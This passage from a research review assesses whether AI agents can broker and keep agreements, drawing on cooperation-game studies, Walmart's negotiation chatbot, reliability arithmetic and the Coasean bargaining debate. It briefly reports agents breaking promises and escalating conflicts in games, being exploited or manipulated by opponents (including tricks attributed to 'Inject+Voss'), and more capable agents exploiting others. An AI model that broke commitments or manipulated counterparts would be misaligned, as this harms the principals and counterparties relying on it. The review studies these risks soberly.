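The table shows how the grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when a model's behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher. The estimates adjust for the model's size, its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and whether it was a reasoning model. They also adjust for the task, the budget and team size.

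| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, weakest-link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More units drawn, O-ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More taken, common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (n.s.) |
| More taken, common pool with penalties | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More given to the group, public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| More paid in, collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

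(n.s. = not statistically distinguishable from zero)

Kumar and colleagues found that models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and much less complete reports, while models that put more effort into the weakest-link game did better only on accuracy. They conclude that cooperative behaviour in games robustly predicts success in the projects, but these mixed results make it hard to say which behaviour a buyer should look for.

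The O-ring result is the most consistent but is hard to interpret. Under the game's rules, the product succeeds if every worker draws 6 of a possible 10 units and fails if every worker draws 5. Drawing more than 6 wastes resources. A higher average could therefore mean better or worse play, depending on where the model started.

The two largest coefficients in the table come from nearly identical games and have opposite signs. A model that took one standard deviation more in both games would gain only 0.13 in quality. Regressions often produce large coefficients with opposite signs when they cannot separate the effects of two closely related measures.

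The margins of error are probably also too narrow. The researchers had game results for only 41 models, no matter how many projects they ran, and their published formula has no term for other differences between those models. They describe the links as associations and don't claim that cooperative habits caused the better reports.

Cleaner evidence comes from an instruction, added to some prompts, to consider what others were thinking. In the games, it moved play toward the group's best outcome by 3.5% of the distance between selfish play and that outcome. In the projects, it made reports slightly more complete, but no more accurate and no better in quality. A remedy that works in games may therefore do little in project work. Because all the teams in a project shared one goal, the study cannot show whether games predict behaviour between agents with rival principals.

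### How people do

People also fail in these games. Teo, like Kumar and colleagues, draws on decades of laboratory research, including work by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which people typically contribute about half their money at the start of a public goods game and less as it goes on. Contributions hold up better when players can punish free-riders. In experiments on common-pool resources, groups without penalties also take too much, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that penalties reduce what people take by 30% to 60%. Elinor Ostrom's studies of real communities showed that people can often manage a shared resource when they can talk, watch each other and punish cheats.

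A fair comparison needs people and agents to play the same game, and three experiments allow one. In the choice of groups that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied, people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while no model punished more than 0.88 times per reward. In Teo's ten-round public goods game, people's contributions declined but the models' did not. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, most models responded much less than people to the size of the risk.

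*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) adds a fourth, a dilemma among neighbours in a network. The agents received the instructions from a human experiment and were told their neighbours were people. The group's cooperation resembled the human result more closely than the individual agents' behaviour did.

Affonso's human figure of 37% is a looser comparison because it averages many experiments with different rules. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare models with people, and every one reports a measurable difference. Some of these studies also rely on figures from earlier research.

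Agents sometimes appear to do better than people for uninteresting reasons. In the weakest-link game, people usually drift down to an effort of 3 or 4 out of 10, while 64% of the models stayed near the best outcome. But some of the smallest models chose numbers close to 10 in nearly every game, including the one in which a high number emptied the common pool, so their high effort in the weakest-link game may only reflect a tendency to choose large numbers.

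The agents' failures are less damning because groups of human strangers with no way to talk or punish each other often fail in experiments too. But such groups are a low standard for a tool meant to help experienced negotiators. On CooperBench, human pairs did far better than pairs of agents.

### Which findings are likely to carry over

From most to least likely:

1. Cooperation depends heavily on the rules. Theory predicts this, people respond to rules in much the same way, and the finding recurs across many models and games. The high scores for contracts will carry over only where somebody can enforce them.
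2. A weaker agent gets its principal a worse deal. Zhu and colleagues found this in simulations, and Anthropic found it again with real people and belongings. The size of the loss will vary with the goods and the models.
3. People like the statements that an AI mediator drafts. This result comes from thousands of real participants, but only from the developers' own tests, and it may not extend to rivals with something to lose.
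4. Capable agents close most of the profitable deals open to them. Several bargaining experiments agree on this. Real opponents will hide more information and try harder to manipulate the agents.
5. Agents that work in teams lose track of each other's plans. Programming is close to real work, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same trouble as older models. Better models and stricter working rules could soon reduce the problem.
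6. Agents break promises and escalate conflicts. Prompts and scoring rules strongly affected these results, and several games rewarded betrayal or punished concessions, so the rates say little about ordinary business.
7. Reasoning makes models selfish. Li and Shirado found large effects in one-off games, but reasoning made little difference in Affonso's survey, and Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference between reasoning models and others.
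8. Exact survival rates and rankings of models. These rest on few runs, change with the wording and the partners, and often describe models that people no longer use.

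## How soon could AI be relied on to broker and keep agreements?

Some companies already let software settle routine supply contracts without anyone approving the result. No experiment comes close to showing that AI could manage the whole process for a treaty between rival states. How soon people could rely on AI therefore depends on the stakes and on which of the four jobs it is given: finding terms, representing a principal, making commitments credible, or dealing with breaches. The evidence is strongest for finding terms and weakest for dealing with breaches.

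### Finding terms

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. About a fifth had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than better deals were worth. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues) describes how the company used a chatbot to negotiate with these suppliers. Staff decide in advance which trade-offs they would accept, such as paying sooner in return for a discount, and the chatbot then presents alternatives to a person at the supplier.

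In the pilot, Walmart invited 100 suppliers, and the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% and gained 35 more days to pay, according to a Harvard Business Review article quoted by ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade event. Later reports give higher savings. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* cites a claim by Pactum, which makes the software, that the average saving is 3%. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* gives 7% to 10%.

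These figures may cover different suppliers and goods, and they don't come from independent sources. DeWitt, for example, was a Walmart vice president. The figures are also weak evidence of whether the chatbot bargains better than a person, since many of these suppliers had never negotiated with a person. But they suggest that a cheap negotiator can make it worthwhile for companies to negotiate contracts they used to ignore.

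MIT Sloan names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that use AI agents for supplier deals at scale, but the three don't delegate to the same degree. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe who has the final say:

| Company | What the AI negotiates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Restocking of low-margin goods it buys often | The AI, within set limits |
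| Maersk | Freight services | A human expert approves the final agreement |
| Vodafone | Maintenance and operations contracts | The AI within set limits, people for critical decisions |

Gartner, a research firm, has forecast that half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027. That could include companies that only use AI to draft emails.

The tools in use may differ from the agents in the experiments. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's 2023 article, the tools are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result, which rules out surprises. A language-model agent that writes its own offers is not guaranteed to be this predictable. Walmart's experience is therefore weak evidence that such agents are ready to replace these tools.

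The best independent evidence is a field experiment that predates today's agents. In *AI and Procurement*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2022) worked with a trading company to request wholesale prices from suppliers on an online platform. Suppliers quoted higher prices to a chatbot than to human buyers, but quotes to the chatbot fell when the buyer signalled that a smart system would recommend which supplier to choose. Savings may therefore depend on what suppliers believe about the software, and they could change their prices again as they learn how it works.

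Newer language-model agents close deals easily in simulation. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run an online business for a simulated year. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal, and in 72 of those the agent had turned down the offer. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50, the models scored between 0.60 and 0.81. But when they bought the same item from the same supplier again, 16 of the 18 tended to pay more than a random reshuffling of the prices they had already won would predict. A human buyer would normally use last month's price as a starting point. Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk's system did learn from repeated rounds with a supplier and got better prices.

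For groups of people, Forethought considers fast facilitation the most achievable of the six coordination technologies it discusses, and notes that commercial services such as Chord already exist. The Habermas Machine worked well in its developers' tests, but no one has yet tested whether it helps people who can veto the result.

### Representing a principal

Walmart's chatbot has little need to infer what its principal wants, because staff have already written down the acceptable trade-offs. Specifying trade-offs in advance is a sensible way to use an unreliable representative, and it explains why deployment has started with standard goods. This approach does not work when the principal can't list the trade-offs beforehand.

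The short interviews in Project Deal were enough for trading used belongings. In a merger or a treaty, an agent would also have to keep its principal's limits secret from opponents who use tricks like those Inject+Voss used in the MIT competition. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and suggests practising on decisions such as the temperature of a shared office.

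Revilla and Saenz warn that a company is responsible for its negotiating software's mistakes, so delegating more to the software increases the company's legal risk.

### Making commitments hold

A supplier that signs a contract with Walmart's chatbot relies on Walmart and the courts to uphold it. The AI finds the terms, and existing institutions make them binding, just as the program made agreements binding in *CoopEval*.

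Agents might therefore take on a large share of ordinary commerce even if they never become trustworthy enough to keep promises voluntarily. Money held in escrow could cover some cases where going to court costs too much. Neither remedy helps much between governments, because no court can force them to pay and few of them would put enough in escrow to outweigh a decisive military advantage. No experiment has tested whether agents could make commitments between governments credible in some other way, and the Diplomacy and crisis experiments give no reason to assume they could.

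### Noticing and judging breaches

Forethought orders its six technologies roughly by how achievable they are with current AI, and puts confidential monitoring last. In the design it describes, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor reads one side's records, asks for anything that seems missing, and reports its conclusions to both organisations. It also reports how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operator then deletes the records.

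Such an auditor would have to be extremely accurate, because breaches are usually rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 records show a breach and the auditor judges each record correctly 99% of the time. It will find about 10 breaches but also flag about 100 records that show no breach, so only about one in eleven flagged records will show a breach. People can check 110 records, so the auditor would be useful as a first filter, but it could not safely impose penalties on its own.

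The inspected party can also forge its records, perhaps with AI. Forethought suggests building a system to distinguish real environments from counterfeit ones and measuring how often it succeeds. Forethought guesses that early uses will be legal and financial audits and supply chain checks.

AI arbitration is closer, and disputes that happen entirely online are the easiest to start with because the arbitrator doesn't have to establish what happened in the physical world. Even a neutral arbitrator would need time to win people's trust, and either courts would have to recognise its decisions or the contract would have to enforce them automatically. None of the experiments on cooperation and bargaining measured how well an agent detects a deliberately hidden breach.

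### Why the experiments don't give a date

A forecast needs results from the same test on successive generations of models. METR has such a series for software tasks. When it revised its tasks, METR (2026) retested 14 models on the new set, and the results mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. Forecasters can start by extending that trend to predict how next year's programming agents will perform.

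Almost no research on cooperation has run the same test on successive generations of models. Curvo and colleagues retested some of the GovSim models, but mostly added others from about the same period. Rehm tested newer models but also changed the rules. Affonso comes closest, with a comparison of three generations of small models from OpenAI and Google, in which the two companies' models moved in opposite directions. Tewolde and colleagues searched the hundreds of benchmarks on popular leaderboards in April 2026 and found only two that dealt with multi-agent settings.

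*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared the general reliability of models released over 24 months. It found only small overall improvements, although the models' abilities had grown much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that must follow company rules, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants. Larger models were generally better at judging their own confidence, but often less consistent from one attempt to the next.

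### Ability is not reliability

An agent that handles each agreement correctly 95% of the time sounds dependable. Its chance of getting through twenty agreements without an error is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If errors are independent, the chance of a clean record is:

| Success rate per agreement | 20 agreements | 100 agreements | 1,000 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
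| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Real errors are not independent. An agent may fail on every clause of a certain kind and on nothing else. Many principals would then see no failures, but an opponent who found the weakness could exploit it repeatedly.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. That length shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. In May 2026, the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to success against the logarithm of task length, and extending such a curve through those two points gives about 27 minutes at 95% and 4 minutes at 99%. This is a rough extrapolation, since the 16-hour figure is only a lower bound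 and the tasks are software problems with no opponent. Still, a negotiation that takes experts weeks is far too long for 99% success to be a reasonable expectation.

Checking can make up for some of this. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and a reviewer catches nine in ten of its errors, the success rate rises to 99.5%, and the chance of completing twenty agreements without an error rises from 36% to 90%. Human approval at Maersk can serve as this kind of check. A second copy of the same model would probably help less, because it is likely to miss the same errors.

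More companies will probably let agents handle small contracts over the next few years, since some already do and mistakes are cheap to correct. There is no similar basis for predicting when AI could be relied on for agreements between rivals.

### The hopeful case

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, gives the most ambitious version in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people harmed by pollution and the people causing it could settle the matter privately if bargaining were cheap enough.

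Suppose a factory's smoke does $50 of harm to each of 100 households, and a filter would cost $3,000. The filter would prevent $5,000 of harm, so everyone could gain if the households paid for it. But if reaching a deal costs each household $40 in time and legal fees, the $4,000 total exceeds the $2,000 net benefit, and they won't make one. If agents cut that cost to $1 per household, the deal becomes worthwhile. Krier imagines such bargains everywhere, with a delivery company paying a fee to send a lorry down a street where a child has asthma, or using another route if that is cheaper.

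Even if bargaining is easy, households could free-ride, as players do in the public goods games. A contract that takes effect only if all 100 households sign prevents this, but it also gives each household a veto, which it can use to demand a bigger share.

Krier proposes a bargaining club for homeowners whose consent a developer needs. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one offer at a common price. If that price has to satisfy everybody, an owner can gain by exaggerating, though Krier argues otherwise. With true minimums of $10,000, $15,000 and $20,000, the common price is $20,000, and the third owner can raise it to $25,000 by claiming to need that much, as long as the developer will still pay. Krier also proposes taxing people on the values they claim, which would make exaggeration costly. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem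 still applies when both sides' values are private, however fast the agents are.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more guarded. They expect agents to sharply cut the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, and to make new kinds of market possible. They also expect congestion and prices that are harder to compare, and call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. Congestion already affects job applications. A reader of Krier's essay points out that AI has made it trivial to send tailored CVs, so employers learn less from an application about who really wants the job.

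Forethought expects commercial incentives to lead businesses to adopt negotiation and arbitration tools, with slower adoption in diplomacy. It worries that the cost of running these tools will favour wealthy users at first.

### The cautious case

If Hammond and colleagues are right that more capable agents are also better at exploiting others, waiting for smarter models could make some conflicts harder to settle.

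A related view is that the obstacles are verification and enforcement, not a lack of intelligence. Diplomats can often see a deal that would leave both countries better off, but neither country can verify that the other is complying or punish it for cheating. Krier accepts much of this. He says that the state must still enforce contracts, and he discusses an objection, which he attributes to the economist Daron Acemoglu, that whoever holds political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later because nobody can enforce a contract against them. Krier replies that public records and automated audits would make those in power lose more by breaking a promise. That might restrain a government that fears its voters, but the argument is weaker when the government controls the auditors.

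The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Krier's examples are mostly disputes inside a country with working courts, while the cautious argument is strongest for disputes between states. Krier mentions those only as something agents might help with one day. *An Economy of AI Agents (2025)* takes the position that the outcome depends on the institutions and infrastructure people choose to build, which fits both views.

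### What would change their minds

Krier's case would weaken if companies ran controlled trials and found that agents' contracts saved nothing after accounting for later disputes, or that suppliers had learned to charge the agents more. It would also weaken if reliability barely improved over the next few generations of models, because people would have to keep checking the agents' work and bargaining would stay expensive.

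People who are cautious about relying on AI to broker and keep agreements should become more confident if each new generation of models breaks fewer agreements and is harder to exploit on a fixed set of cooperation tests with adaptive opponents and real money. Better bargaining scores alone should not persuade them.

Monitoring and arbitration need their own tests. Forethought proposes running checking tools on old cases whose documents are now public, such as the Enron emails, and having an AI arbitrator issue non-binding rulings on real disputes alongside a human arbitrator. Researchers could also plant violations in a company's records, let its staff try to conceal them, and count how many an AI auditor finds and how many secrets it leaks. The most persuasive evidence would be two rivals accepting an AI arbitrator's ruling when one of them loses something important by it.
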